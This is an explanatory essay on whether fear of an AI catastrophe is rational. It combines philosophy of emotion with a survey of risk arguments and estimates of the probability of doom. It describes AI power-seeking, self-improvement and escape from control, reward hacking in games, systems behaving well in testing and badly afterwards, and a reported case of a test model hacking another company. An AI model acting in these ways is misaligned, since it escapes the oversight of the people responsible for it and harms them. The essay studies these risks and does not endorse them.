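# Is it rational to fear an AI catastrophe? Warranted fear, public alarm and its effect on other decisions

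## What does it mean to call a fear rational?

Philosophers of emotion study what emotions are and when they are appropriate, including when fear is rational. Psychologists study the related question of how fear affects people's decisions. Both questions now also apply to fear of AI, because some of the people who build advanced AI systems say publicly that such systems could kill everyone, and the rest of the public reads these warnings.

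Suppose a pharmacist who knows nothing about computing reads the CBS News story *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* over lunch in September 2026. The estimate is for the next decade and comes from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making AI systems act as people intend) at Anthropic, one of the largest AI companies. The story frightens her, and she is still afraid that evening.

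Her brother tells her that she is being irrational. He could mean that AI is not dangerous, or that it may be, but one news story doesn't give her good grounds for thinking so. He might accept that some fear is reasonable but think she feels too much. He might also think that the fear is doing her no good, that nobody has a duty to feel it, or that it has begun to affect unrelated decisions. She could concede any one of these points and still dispute the others, so it helps to have a separate word for each.

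### Fitting, warranted and proportionate fear

When a hiker meets a grizzly bear, his fear is fitting, because the bear is dangerous and danger is what fear responds to. Philosophers use the term "formal object" for the general feature that makes a given kind of emotion fitting. Danger is the formal object of fear, wrongdoing is that of anger, and the loss of something valuable is that of grief. Someone who fears a harmless house spider is also afraid of something in particular, but his fear is not fitting because the spider isn't dangerous, even if the fear is common and he can't help it.

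Blatter (2024), in *A Paradox of Past-Directed Fear*, defines danger as a probability, above zero and below one, of harm to something valued. There is nothing to fear if the harm is practically impossible, and sadness fits better than fear once the harm has happened, because it is then a loss. An alternative is to say that fear fits whatever is frightening. Some philosophers accept this kind of circularity, but it does little to help a person decide whether a particular thing is worth fearing.

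A fear can be warranted even when there is no danger. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a swimmer sees a shark moving alongside her, but it is a realistic replica that marine biologists are steering by remote control. Her fear is unfitting because nothing there is dangerous, but it is warranted because all her evidence supports the belief that she is in danger. Conversely, a man who dreads a bridge because of his horoscope has an unwarranted fear, even if the bridge turns out to have a cracked girder.

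Whether a fear is fitting therefore depends on how things are, while whether it is warranted depends on the person's evidence. The pharmacist's fear may be warranted even if the feared event was never going to happen, or unwarranted even if it was going to happen. Some writers do not separate the two terms. In *Fitting Anxiety and Prudent Anxiety*, the philosopher James Fritz considers only what he calls subjective fittingness, meaning fit with the world as it appears from the person's evidence, which is the same as warrant here.

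Szanto and Tietjen (2025), in *The Appropriateness of Political Emotions*, describe what they call the standard account, which they credit to the philosophers Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson. On this account, an emotion must have the right size as well as the right shape. The size condition, called proportionality, requires an emotion's strength to match the importance of its object. In Szanto and Tietjen's example, a colleague's remark really was offensive, so resentment has the right shape, but if the offence was slight, raging resentment is too strong and mild indignation would do. Similarly, a wasp at a picnic is a little dangerous, so a little alarm fits it, but terror does not unless the picnicker has an allergy. Some philosophers add a condition on duration, since anger at an insult may no longer fit after a sincere apology.

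### Prudent fear, and why a bribe is the wrong kind of reason

An emotion is prudent when having it is good for the person who has it. Prudence and fit often go together, since fear of the bear may keep the hiker alive, but an emotion can have either one without the other. In one of the Stanford Encyclopedia's cases, a man in a burning house panics, ignores the fireman's directions and dies after running through the nearest door, which leads to the one part of the house with no exit. His fear is fitting, because the fire is as dangerous as he feels it to be, but it is not prudent. In another case, a customer who has lost his receipt flies into a rage at a shop clerk and gets his refund. His anger is prudent because it gets him the refund, even though it doesn't fit anything the clerk did.

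Fritz gives a cleaner example, in which an eccentric billionaire promises you a thousand dollars if you feel no amusement at a very funny joke. You now have an excellent reason not to be amused, but the joke is as funny as before. Philosophers call the money a reason of the wrong kind because it counts in favour of not being amused but has no bearing on whether the joke is funny, which is what amusement responds to.

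The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitting Attitude Theories of Value* describes the philosopher Joseph Raz's test for telling such reasons apart. Suppose that a demon will punish you unless you desire a cup of mud. Thinking about the threat may make you wish that you desired the mud, and you might try to bring the desire about, perhaps by hypnosis, but the threat will not itself make you want the mud. If somebody convinced you that the mud was tasty and nourishing, you would simply start to want it. People can respond directly to a reason of the right kind, whereas a reason of the wrong kind can at most lead them to try to bring about the attitude in themselves.

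Advice about fear is full of reasons of the wrong kind, most of them well meant. When the pharmacist's brother says that worrying will ruin her sleep, he may be right, and she may do well to put her phone away earlier. A campaigner who tells her that frightened voters get laws passed has given her a reason to want to be afraid, but neither person has told her anything about whether AI is dangerous.

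Bribes and demons are easy to recognize as wrong-kind reasons because the reward plainly comes from outside the object of the attitude. Some wrong-kind reasons are harder to spot. A joke's cruelty is part of the joke, and philosophers disagree about whether it makes the joke less funny or only makes it wrong to laugh. Raz's test may fail here too, since a listener angered by the cruelty will not be amused and may conclude that the joke was never funny. With fear, the most likely case of this sort is "there is nothing you can do about it." That describes the threat and sounds like a reason for calm, but a danger that nobody can avert still seems to be a danger.

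Moral reasons for and against an emotion raise the same difficulty. A joke at a funeral may be funny even if it is wrong to laugh. A father who feels nothing as his small child wanders towards a busy road seems to fall short as a father, whether or not he moves in time. An emotion is morally called for when its absence would be a failing of that kind, and people make such demands of one another about large threats. The activist Greta Thunberg told the World Economic Forum in 2019, "I want you to panic", and later that year Donald Trump told her on Twitter to chill. Mosquera and Jylhä (2022), in *How to Feel About Climate Change?*, use that exchange to show how people correct each other's feelings about the climate, usually without saying which standard they are applying. Somebody who calls Thunberg's fear excessive might mean that the planet is in less danger than she thinks, or that a teenager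 should not have to live with such a feeling. Evidence about the climate is relevant to the first complaint but hardly at all to the second.

### Fear, anxiety and calm belief

The hiker who faces the bear feels fear. If he later hears a noise outside his tent that could be the bear or the wind, what he feels is closer to anxiety. Fear is a response to something a person takes to be dangerous, while anxiety, or worry, is a response to a bad outcome that is still uncertain. Fritz's account of anxiety has two conditions: the outcome would be bad, and the person's evidence leaves open whether it will happen. One of his everyday examples is a possible gas leak in the flat. He uses the word for reasonable degrees of anxiety as well as for disorders and overreactions.

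The line between the two is not sharp. If danger is simply a probability of harm, as Blatter holds, then fear also involves uncertainty, and the pharmacist probably feels some of each. In everyday speech and in most polls, "fear" and "worry" mean much the same thing.

Fear differs from a calm belief that something is dangerous. A seismologist who lives on a fault line may know the odds of a major earthquake better than anyone else in the city and still sleep soundly. Other people stand on a transparent platform over the Grand Canyon and are terrified, even though they correctly judge that it will hold them. Philosophers call an emotion recalcitrant when it persists against the person's own judgement. Some think of it as a harmless illusion, like a pencil that looks bent in a glass of water. The philosopher Bennett Helm objects that there is nothing irrational about seeing the pencil as bent,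 but there is about the terror, which moves people to act against their own beliefs.

The seismologist differs from the hiker mainly in that the danger doesn't hold her attention or give her an urge to act. The hiker's fear fixes his mind on how the bear is moving and how he might escape, and shuts out nearly everything else. That is useful on a trail. But because fear has these effects, deciding whether to fear something involves more than deciding whether it is dangerous. A person could fully accept Hubinger's estimate and still wonder what they would gain from being frightened by it.

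### What an AI catastrophe is, and why it is speculative

An AI catastrophe is an event in which AI systems kill or permanently disempower most or all of humanity. Hubinger's remark concerns the killing. Disempowerment would leave people alive but permanently without any say in what happens to them. The definition excludes much that people reasonably dislike or fear about AI, such as lost jobs, fraud and surveillance. It also excludes the incidents so far in which AI systems have done damage that nobody asked for. CBS News reported that in July 2026 an AI model that OpenAI was testing hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. This was serious for both companies, and it may well be evidence about worse things, but it falls far short of an AI catastrophe.

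Such a catastrophe is speculative because it has never happened, so its probability must come from argument and judgement rather than counted cases. A nervous passenger can look up how many flights crash per million, but there is no similar record for civilisations that built machines more capable than themselves. Hubinger's own figure is a judgement about systems that do not yet exist. Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?* reports that he rates the risk from existing models as low and worries about future ones that could improve themselves and escape human control. A crewed Moon landing was speculative in 1960, so the word does not mean that something is unlikely or silly. It describes where a probability comes from, and leaves open how high the probability is and how far anyone should trust it.

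### Which decisions a fear belongs to

The brother's last possible complaint was about how the fear affects her choices. Psychologists classify emotions by their relation to the decision being made. An integral emotion is about the decision or one of its options. An incidental emotion comes from somewhere else but is present when the person decides. *The Arithmetic of Emotion* (Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues, 2016) gives a passing mood as its example.

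A traveller who drives because of a fear of flying acts on an integral emotion, one that arises from the decision itself. *Emotion and Decision Making* (Lerner, Li and colleagues, 2014) uses this case to show how integral emotions can mislead, because driving kills more people than flying over the same distance. It illustrates incidental emotion, which comes from something unrelated to the decision, with a 1983 experiment by Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky. Participants read newspaper stories chosen to lift or lower their mood, then estimated how many people die of various causes, such as heart disease. Those who had read the unhappy stories gave more pessimistic estimates, whether or not the cause of death resembled anything in the story.

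Spillover is the influence of a fear on a decision whose outcome does not depend on the thing feared. Lerner and colleagues call the wider phenomenon, which also includes anger and sadness, the carryover of incidental emotion. The same fear can be integral to one decision and incidental to another. If the pharmacist stops paying into her pension because she doubts that anyone will be around to draw it, she may be making a mistake, but this is not spillover, because the pension's value in thirty years depends on whether an AI catastrophe happens first. If she refuses to let her son go to a climbing wall on Saturday because everything has felt less safe since she read the article, that is spillover, because no AI system affects what happens at the wall. According to Lerner and colleagues, carryover typically happens without awareness, and she may sincerely believe that she is worried about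 the ropes.

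## Can fear fit a catastrophe that is uncertain and so far only imagined?

Few people doubt that an AI catastrophe would be bad. Doubts about fearing one arise because it has never happened and may never happen, and most people have only imagined it. The standard account of fear takes danger to be a probability of harm. The pharmacist values her own life, her son's life and many other things that an AI catastrophe would destroy, so on this account whether her fear fits depends on how probable the catastrophe is. The account doesn't yet specify how small a probability can be and still count as a danger, or whether that probability has to be a feature of the world or only of her evidence.

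### How small a chance still counts

Fritz's Simple View holds that anxiety about an outcome is fitting if and only if the outcome would be bad and the evidence leaves open whether it will happen. On this view, anxiety can be fitting no matter how soon the outcome might come or whether the person could do anything about it.

Fritz tests the view on a case called Terrible Lottery. Somebody has entered you, against your will, in a draw with 999 blank slips of paper and one with your name on it. Nothing happens if a blank comes out, but if your name comes out, you must give away all your most prized possessions and spend three months in solitary confinement. Your chance of losing is 1 in 1,000, and it would be strange to tell somebody who was anxious before the draw that she had misjudged her situation. Fritz then raises the number of blanks to 99,999, which makes the chance 1 in 100,000, and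 holds that some anxiety still fits. He invites anybody who disagrees to imagine a worse penalty.

Hubinger's estimate of 10% is a hundred times the chance in the first draw and ten thousand times the chance in the second. Even if his estimate is a hundred times too high, the chance of catastrophe is the same as in the first draw, and the penalty is far worse. So if Fritz is right about the lottery, the pharmacist's brother can't dismiss her fear just by pointing out that a catastrophe probably won't happen, because a bad draw is unlikely too.

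The comparison is weak in one respect, because the lottery's odds come from counting slips, whereas a person who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 may mean little more than "hardly any". Not knowing the odds may leave a question less settled, which would support anxiety on the Simple View, but a made-up number can't do this on its own. If a stranger told you that there was a 1 in 1,000 chance of your house turning to glass, you would learn very little about your house. We need to know what kind of evidence leaves an outcome open.

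One answer is that fear can fit a catastrophe with any probability between 0 and 1. Fritz leaves this open when he presents the lottery, but in *Hope, Worry, and Suspension of Judgment* (Fritz 2022) he argues against a similar view, which he calls the Possibility Threshold. On that view, worry meets the evidential condition as long as it is possible, given your evidence, that the thing will happen and possible that it won't. He prefers the Suspension Threshold, on which worry meets the condition if and only if it would be rational to suspend judgement about whether the thing will happen. Suspending judgement here means having an intermediate degree of confidence, short of both belief and disbelief. Merely putting the question off doesn't count.

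His argument starts from a baseball fan who spends the season worrying that his team will miss the playoffs. The team qualifies, and every reliable source he can find confirms it, but he goes on worrying. His worry no longer fits. Yet most philosophers who study knowledge are fallibilists, who think you can know something even though some possibility of error remains, and there is a slight chance that all those sources are mistaken. A fallibilist who accepts the Possibility Threshold therefore has to say that the fan's worry still fits. The Suspension Threshold avoids this, because it would be irrational for him to suspend judgment about whether his team qualified.

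Fritz's example of an outcome too exotic to worry about is being murdered by Bigfoot tonight. A careful person might hesitate to call the probability exactly zero. If any probability above zero is enough, then a little anxiety is fitting about Bigfoot and every other monster anyone could describe. If worry is fitting only when it is rational to suspend judgement, then worry about Bigfoot isn't fitting, because you can rationally believe that he won't murder you tonight.

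The lottery example suggests that a minimum probability, such as one in a million, is too simple a test of whether something merits worry. Suppose the chance that every sports report is wrong about the playoffs is 1 in 100,000, the same as the chance that the person's name will come up in the lottery. The fan should believe the reports. Many philosophers think the person in the lottery should not flatly believe that her name won't come up, because her evidence is purely statistical and nothing about her slip sets it apart from the others. Others think the lottery is special because it makes the possibility of being wrong so salient. On either explanation, one outcome can merit worry when another, equally improbable outcome does not.

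If any probability is enough for fear to be fitting, fear of an AI catastrophe easily passes the test, but so does fear of Bigfoot, so passing it does little to support the fear. If the brother wants to compare his sister's fear to a fear of Bigfoot, he has to show that the question is closed, so that she can reasonably just believe that no AI catastrophe will happen. That is harder to show for AI than for Bigfoot. If a large ape lived in the woods, somebody would probably have found its bones by now, so the absence of bones is good evidence that there is no such animal. The absence of past AI catastrophes is weaker evidence that there won't be one, because the systems that people such as Hubinger worry about don't exist yet, so the brother would need evidence about AI itself.

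The answer can also depend on which outcome the pharmacist fears. The claim that AI systems will kill everyone tonight is different from the claim that they will do so at some point this century, and Hubinger himself rates the risk from existing models as low. She may be entitled to believe that AI won't kill her tonight while leaving open whether it will in the next thirty years. In that case, lying awake at three in the morning listening for something isn't fitting, even if some fear for her son's middle age is.

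The size of a possible loss may affect whether fear of it is fitting. Fritz discusses a case from the philosopher Jessica Brown in which Liz, who knows that she was born in England, is offered a bet. She wins £1 if she was born there and loses her home if she wasn't. If she unwisely accepts, she might well start to take seriously the possibility that her parents lied to her. Fritz thinks it is at least permissible for her to reopen the question of where she was born, in which case her worry can fit.

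I think the least comfortable part of the view is that if high stakes can reopen the question of where Liz was born, they might reopen almost any question on which everybody's life depends. Anyone can raise the stakes by imagining a worse catastrophe, so the Suspension Threshold would admit many of the worries it was meant to exclude. Fritz partly answers this objection. He says that calling the worry fitting loses much of its appeal if keeping an open mind really would be irrational, and that the usefulness of being careful when a lot is at stake is the wrong kind of reason. The safest way to apply this to AI is to examine the evidence more closely when the stakes are higher, but to judge whether the question is open by the evidence alone.

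A catastrophe can also be too certain for fear to fit. *Inquiring about the future* puts fear in a small class of "emotions of uncertainty", along with hope, and holds that hoping for something is incompatible with knowing it. Spinoza thought that neither emotion ever came without the other. Worry therefore no longer fits somebody who is certain that AI will kill everyone. Fritz says that a person who is bound to lose her house can fittingly mourn it or feel despondent, but not worry about whether she will lose it. Blatter suggests dread, terror or despair for a guaranteed harm, though he admits that this case is controversial. The pharmacist has no such certainty, and part of what makes her anxious is that things may turn out fine.

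### "Either it will happen or it won't"

People sometimes respond to fears about the future by saying that the thing will either happen or not. Blatter uses a very similar idea to raise a serious problem for the standard account.

Suppose you have put a lot of money into a single stock. Your broker calls to say that the market has just crashed, and then your phone dies. You are afraid that you have lost everything, and almost anybody would call that fear warranted. But your money is already either gone or safe. If danger is a chance of harm out in the world, you are no longer in danger, because the probability that this crash has wiped you out is now either 1 or 0. You know this even though you don't know which it is. On the usual definition, a fear is warranted only if you are justified in thinking it fitting. You can't be justified in thinking that when you know there is no danger of the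 required kind, so on this account your fear is unwarranted.

Blatter argues that treating the probability as a person's degree of belief also causes problems. If something is dangerous whenever a person believes to some degree that it will harm her, then practically every fear fits, including fears based on a silly mistake. If danger depends instead on the degree of belief that her evidence supports, then fitting and warranted fear become the same thing, and we could no longer say that the swimmer beside the replica shark has a warranted fear that doesn't fit.

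Blatter's solution is to define warrant first, without mentioning fit. A fear is warranted if your evidence justifies a non-trivial degree of belief that something has harmed or will harm a thing you value. It is fitting if it would still be warranted once you were ideally informed. By these definitions, the investor's fear is warranted but not fitting, since a fully informed investor would feel relief or sadness.

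Some of what people don't know about AI may already be settled, like the fate of the stock. For example, it may already be a fact that the methods companies use to control today's systems would fail on much more capable ones, though nobody is in a position to know it. If the universe is deterministic, every future event is already settled, and Blatter points out that a standard based on objective chances would then make all fear of the future unfitting. On his own account, the pharmacist's warrant depends on her evidence, so her fear is warranted whether or not the outcome is already settled, and knowing that it either will or won't happen gives her no reason to be less afraid.

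This account is somewhat vague about what counts as being ideally informed. An observer who knew the entire future would know whether an AI catastrophe was coming and would have no uncertainty left to be afraid of, so by that standard no fear of a future event could fit. Blatter leans towards a more moderate standard, such as the information a person could reasonably get, but doesn't commit to one. The choice seems to matter more for AI than for his other main example, someone who fears that her mother was on a plane that crashed. The airline has a passenger list, but nobody has a comparable document about AI, so it is much easier to say whether a fear of an AI catastrophe is warranted than whether it fits.

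Blatter also thinks that fear about a settled matter tends to make people want to find out the truth, while fear of a bear makes them want to get away from it. If so, it is not surprising that someone who is frightened about AI and can't run from it reads about it.

### Fear of something that doesn't exist yet

Philosophers disagree about whether fear is always about the future. Aristotle defined it as a disturbance that comes from picturing a future evil. Carolyn Price argues that fear always concerns a present threat, and that what we feel about future threats is a mood of apprehension. If she is right, nobody today is strictly afraid of a future AI catastrophe, even if they feel intense apprehension about it.

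In *Frightening Times*, Bordini and Torrengo (2020) reply with the case of Jack, who has broken the law and knows that the police are on their way. His arrest is in the future, but his heart is pounding, his mind is on something specific, and he is thinking about how to escape. His state seems to have everything that fear requires.

*Fear of the Past* (Bordini and Torrengo, 2021) gives a two-dimensional account of fear, in which each fear involves two places in time. When you are afraid of a growling dog, the dog is in front of you now and the bite is still to come. On this account, you take the dog to be dangerous because you are aware that it might bite. An essay in Psyche presents the same idea by calling the dog the "topic" of the fear and the bite its "target". The topic can be past, present or future. The target is normally in your future, but in some cases it is later than the topic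 but already past, as when a parent realises in the afternoon that her daughter may have gone skating alone that morning.

This lets the pharmacist say more exactly what she fears. The target is the catastrophe, or what it would do to her family. The topic might be the chatbot on her phone, the next model a company plans to build, the competition between companies, or a machine that nobody has designed. These are different fears, and one may be fitting when another isn't. If Hubinger is right about existing models, the pharmacist is probably wrong to see the chatbot as the source of danger, but her fear could still fit if its topic is the process that leads to more capable systems. That process already exists. The harm may be decades away, just as the bite is a few seconds away, but on the two-dimensional account this delay doesn't by itself stop fear from fitting.

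The distinction also shows that two probabilities are involved, as Blatter observes of the stock market. There is the probability of the crash and the probability of ruin given the crash, and the danger of ruin by that route is one multiplied by the other. For AI, the corresponding calculation is:

P(catastrophe) = P(someone builds systems capable of it) × P(catastrophe, given that they do)

Suppose, for illustration, that someone puts the first factor at 50% and the second at 2%. The product is 1%, ten times the chance in the first version of Terrible Lottery. A sceptic has to argue that one of the factors is zero to show that there is no danger, but to show that the danger is too low to merit worry, he has to argue that one of them is small enough, or well enough understood, for that person to simply believe that the catastrophe won't happen.

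### A danger that no individual can prevent

The accounts so far cover only the danger and what a person knows of it. De Vignemont (2024), in *Fear beyond danger*, points out that we are less afraid the more we feel able to handle a situation, and that some people face real danger calmly. She concludes that fear responds to whether a situation is unsafe, not merely whether it is dangerous. Whether it is unsafe depends partly on the threat (is the snake dangerous?) and partly on our ability to deal with it (is it under control?). A snake handler who stays calm near a snake that frightens a hiker has not necessarily overlooked anything.

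The pharmacist has no control over AI development. If fear responds to what is unsafe, then "there is nothing you can do about it" is a reason for her to be more afraid, though people usually say it to make someone less afraid. But her safety seems to depend less on her own control than on whether AI developers and governments can keep the systems under control. An airline passenger can't fly the plane, but is safe because the pilot can. An engineer at an AI company who feels calm because she runs the safety tests is in the handler's position only if the tests work.

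Other philosophers conclude nearly the opposite from a lack of control. Charlie Kurth holds that anxiety is fitting only when a person has reason to assess a threat further and take steps to reduce her exposure to it. On one version of this idea, anxiety doesn't fit a catastrophe that the pharmacist can't influence and has no reason to plan around.

Fritz has two replies. The first is that the usefulness of anxiety looks like a bribe, a reason of the wrong kind, and anyone who disagrees has to explain why usefulness should affect fit. The second is a pair of counterexamples. In High-Stakes Surgery, someone you love has just had an operation, and they are equally likely to be healthy now or to have suffered serious and irreparable harm. You have to wait five minutes to find out which. In Dangerous Toy, you are watching a child play with a toy that has about a 5% chance of slipping and blinding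 the child in one eye, and an unbreakable transparent barrier keeps you from reaching them. You can't do anything in either case, yet anxiety plainly fits in both.

I find the cases more persuasive than the general argument. A defender of Kurth could perhaps explain why usefulness matters to fit, but it would be very odd to tell the person in the hospital corridor that her anxiety misrepresents her situation. And if five minutes of helplessness don't make anxiety unfitting, it is hard to see why thirty years would. That doesn't mean that feeling anxious for so long would do her any good, and Fritz himself thinks that feeling all the anxiety that fits would be bad for almost anyone.

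### Is it like being afraid of a film monster?

The brother could also object that his sister has seen machines wipe people out in films, but nobody has seen it happen in real life. Perhaps she fears AI the way a cinemagoer fears what is on the screen.

Fear of something only imagined is puzzling. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emotional Responses to Fiction* traces the puzzle, known as the paradox of fiction, to a 1975 paper by the philosopher Colin Radford. We seem to feel real fear and pity about fictional characters and events. We also seem to have such emotions only about things we believe are real, but we don't believe the characters and events are real. Either at least one of these claims is false or our emotions don't make sense.

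Radford thought that fear of fictional things doesn't make sense. In a follow-up article in 1977, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Paradox of Fiction*, he wrote that people need to believe a thing exists to be "unpuzzlingly, rationally, or coherently frightened" by it. In his view, a viewer's response to a film monster is a brute reaction that overrides what the viewer knows, which is why audiences often end up laughing at themselves.

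Kendall Walton gave a different answer. In his best-known example, Charles watches a horror film about a terrible green slime. When the slime turns towards the camera and speeds up, Charles shrieks and clutches his chair, though he knows he is in no danger. Walton concludes that Charles isn't really afraid of the slime. He is playing a game of make-believe with the film as a prop, much as children use a dining table as a dungeon, and what he feels as part of the game is "quasi-fear". Plenty of people find this hard to accept. *Quasi-Emotions Revisited* (Van Leeuwen, 2024) mentions a graduate student who presented the idea at a conference and found the audience "quite unsympathetic".

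Radford and Walton agree that Charles doesn't believe the slime can hurt him, so it doesn't much matter for the objection about AI which of them is right. The pharmacist, however, believes that AI might hurt her. Radford's condition is most sensibly read as requiring her to believe that the harm is a real possibility, and she does. If it required her to believe that the catastrophe already exists, it would also be incoherent for Jack to fear his arrest, or for anyone to worry about a gas leak that may not be there. Neither a future event nor a fictional one exists now, but the future one may still happen.

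Inaction is evidence that a fear is make-believe only when the person could have done something about the danger. The brother could point out that the pharmacist finished her lunch and went back to work, and Radford noticed that when a character is attacked on stage, we don't try to do anything about it or think that we should. But the person waiting for news of the operation also just sits there, and nobody would accuse her of make-believe. The pharmacist may also think somebody ought to act, whereas Charles doesn't think that anyone should call the army.

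### Alief, and how to tell which fear you have

A more troubling version of the objection is that she believes in the danger, but her fear doesn't come from that belief. Gendler (2007), in *Alief and Belief*, argues that much behaviour comes from a more primitive state, which she calls alief. An alief is a bundle of associations that includes a way of seeing the situation, a feeling and an impulse to act. Something in a person's surroundings or thoughts sets them all off at once. The visitors on the glass walkway over the Grand Canyon believe it will hold them, but they also have an alief that Gendler puts into words as "Not a safe place to be! Get off!!" Charles has an alief about a two-eyed creature heading towards him.

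Gendler also cites the psychologist Paul Rozin's finding that people were reluctant to eat chocolate fudge shaped like dog faeces, though they knew it was fudge. She sets her own watch five minutes fast, and it makes her hurry even while she is thinking that the watch is wrong.

She distinguishes alief from doubt. The visitors on the walkway and Charles in the cinema believe they are safe, and would bet on it if asked. The visitors don't think they are taking a small risk, and Charles doesn't leave thinking he was lucky that the slime stayed on the screen.

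Not everyone accepts that alief is a distinct state. Kwong (2012), in *Resisting Aliefs*, argues that ordinary beliefs and desires can fully explain many of Gendler's cases. Albahari (2014) accepts alief as a real category but thinks it explains less than Gendler claims. The argument about AI requires only that some fears be recalcitrant, whatever we call the state behind them.

Gendler's remark about Charles suggests a test. Suppose fifty years pass, AI systems become far more capable than people, and nothing terrible happens. If the pharmacist would then think "we were lucky" or "so it was safe after all", she had been treating the catastrophe as a real possibility. A visitor may well be relieved to get off the glass walkway, but she isn't relieved to learn that the glass was strong enough, because she never doubted it.

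The pharmacist's response to reassurance would also help show what her fear is based on. Telling Charles that the slime is only a picture doesn't help, because he knows that already. If the pharmacist saw excellent evidence that AI systems could never escape human control, and came to believe it, a fear based on her belief should fade. If she accepted the evidence completely but was just as frightened by every picture of a robot, something like alief would be the better explanation. She may well have both kinds of fear, since a fear can begin with a film, gain a reasonable basis in what she later reads, and still flare up at pictures.

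None of this counts against imagination itself. The Psyche essay describes a person who hears of a plane crash and vividly pictures her mother on board, down to the seat, the moment of impact and the funeral. Picturing it makes the danger feel as though it were happening now, which may intensify her fear. But she doesn't know whether her mother was on the plane, and that gives her a reason to be afraid that doesn't depend on what she pictures. The same can be true of fear of an AI catastrophe. Since nobody can remember one, imagining it is the only way to think about it in any detail.

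Imagining a catastrophe doesn't provide evidence that it is likely. Suppose the pharmacist watches a film about murderous robots on Friday and is twice as frightened on Saturday. Her earlier fear may have been warranted, but the increase isn't, because she has learned nothing about AI in between.

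## Does the evidence about AI support the fear?

The pharmacist's brother needs evidence about AI to show that the question is closed. Nobody has observed an AI catastrophe, so the case against him rests mostly on argument, and the best-known argument concerns power. *Artificial Intelligence: Arguments for Catastrophic Risk*, by Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, divides that argument into four questions, and critics have questioned the answer to each.

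### The argument from power-seeking

An AI system might seek power even though nobody asked it to, because resources, self-preservation and influence help with so many different goals. Philosophers call this the Instrumental Convergence Thesis. For example, a system whose only goal is to prove mathematical theorems would still benefit from staying switched on and from having money, which pays for research assistants and computers. The main doubt is whether the thesis applies to the systems people will build. Developers and training data will shape the goals of those systems, and what helps with most possible goals may not help with theirs. Eric Drexler goes further and argues that people can build advanced AI that has no goals in this sense. But a system that pursues goals is well suited to long, complicated tasks, which gives companies a reason to build one.

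A system that seeks power might not get any. It would have to be very good at things that bring power, such as persuading people, designing weapons or playing the stock market, though it wouldn't have to be conscious. Cheap copying could also make such systems very numerous, or people might simply hand power over, for example by letting AI control military drones. Many writers expect the necessary abilities to come from AI that improves AI. In the philosopher David Chalmers's version, AI that matches people soon leads to AI that surpasses most of them, which soon leads to AI far beyond them. He assumes that more intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems:

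C = a × I

Here I is the amount of intelligence available, C is the capacity to design intelligent systems, and a is a positive constant. Bales and colleagues point out that the formula makes sense only if amounts of intelligence can be multiplied. If we can only rank minds, then "ten per cent more intelligent" means nothing. Even if it means something, returns may diminish, as Chalmers allows. He also shows that the argument doesn't need the word "intelligence", since it works for any ability that can be used to increase itself, such as skill at training AI systems.

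The third question is why powerful AI would cause a catastrophe. The usual answer is that it would compete with people for resources and try to stop them from interfering. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon doubt that a system with general intelligence would keep a destructive goal, because such intelligence includes the ability to reflect on one's goals and revise them. Bales and colleagues reply that plenty of people in history have threatened large parts of humanity without revising their goals. Rory Svarc objects that countries also have conflicting goals and seek power, yet they seldom destroy one another. But that is partly because countries can hurt each other, and people may be unable to hurt a system vastly more powerful than they are.

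Designers do not reliably get the AI system they meant to build. This weakens the reassurance offered by the psychologist Steven Pinker and others, who stress that people design these systems and can regulate them, and that a company that unleashed a catastrophe would ruin its own business. In a boat-racing video game, developers rewarded an AI system for scoring points, and it steered the boat in circles collecting points instead of winning the race. Another system learned to collect shields as protection against monsters and kept collecting them where there were no monsters. These mistakes were harmless and easy to see. A more capable system might behave well during testing and badly afterwards, and competition could push companies to release it before they discovered the problem.

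Bales and colleagues consider the main questions unsettled and recommend reading the arguments as attempts to show that a catastrophe is plausible rather than likely. Joseph Carlsmith, who developed one of the most careful of these arguments, put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 above 10%. David Thorstad questions whether the risk is big enough to merit serious concern.

### Four ways to survive

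A sceptic only has to doubt one step of the argument, which makes scepticism look easy. *AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, describes four ways humanity might survive and argues that they are as speculative as the stories of destruction.

In the first story, which they call technical plateau, the science proves too hard and nobody ever builds AI powerful enough to destroy humanity. Recent progress counts against this. According to the Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the independent AI safety organisation METR spent 11 weeks investigating Anthropic and found that the company had made about two years' worth of progress in one year. METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI itself and saw no sign of a significant bottleneck, though human researchers remained in control. One year at one company can't rule out a later barrier,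 but anyone who relies on this story now has to explain where the barrier is.

Humanity might instead ban the dangerous research, which Cappelen and colleagues call cultural plateau. A ban would be difficult because AI development is a race, and anyone who stops leaves the rewards to a rival. An accident could turn people against the research, as the Hindenburg disaster turned them against airships, but cars remain legal even though crashes kill more than a million people a year. In 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a voluntary global slowdown, which is much less than a lasting ban. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, but President Trump and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, did not.

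Cappelen and colleagues use "alignment" for a story in which powerful AI systems merely have no reason to destroy us, perhaps because the systems care only about obscure mathematics. But they doubt that developers would stop there. If a company built a system that promptly left for outer space and harmed nobody, the company would go back to work on one it could use. CBS News quoted Hubinger as saying that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence."

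In the last story, oversight, dangerous systems exist but people always detect them and switch them off. Every safety measure can fail, for example because an operator is tired or a switch sticks, and small risks add up. If oversight had a 0.1% chance of failing disastrously each year, the chance of at least one disaster in a thousand years would be about 63%.

### How the chance of doom follows

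Cappelen and colleagues treat the stories as four layers of protection. Humanity is destroyed only if every layer fails, so the probability of doom, often written P(doom), is a product:

P(doom) = P(technical plateau fails) × P(cultural plateau fails, given that) × P(alignment fails, given both) × P(oversight fails, given all three)

They compare this to tossing four biased coins, where a single head saves everyone. Their examples give the results below. Each figure in the middle columns is the chance that a story fails, given that the earlier ones have failed.

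| | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | P(doom) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 6% |
| Alignment fan | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 22% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 0.95 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 48% |
| Pessimist | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 66% |

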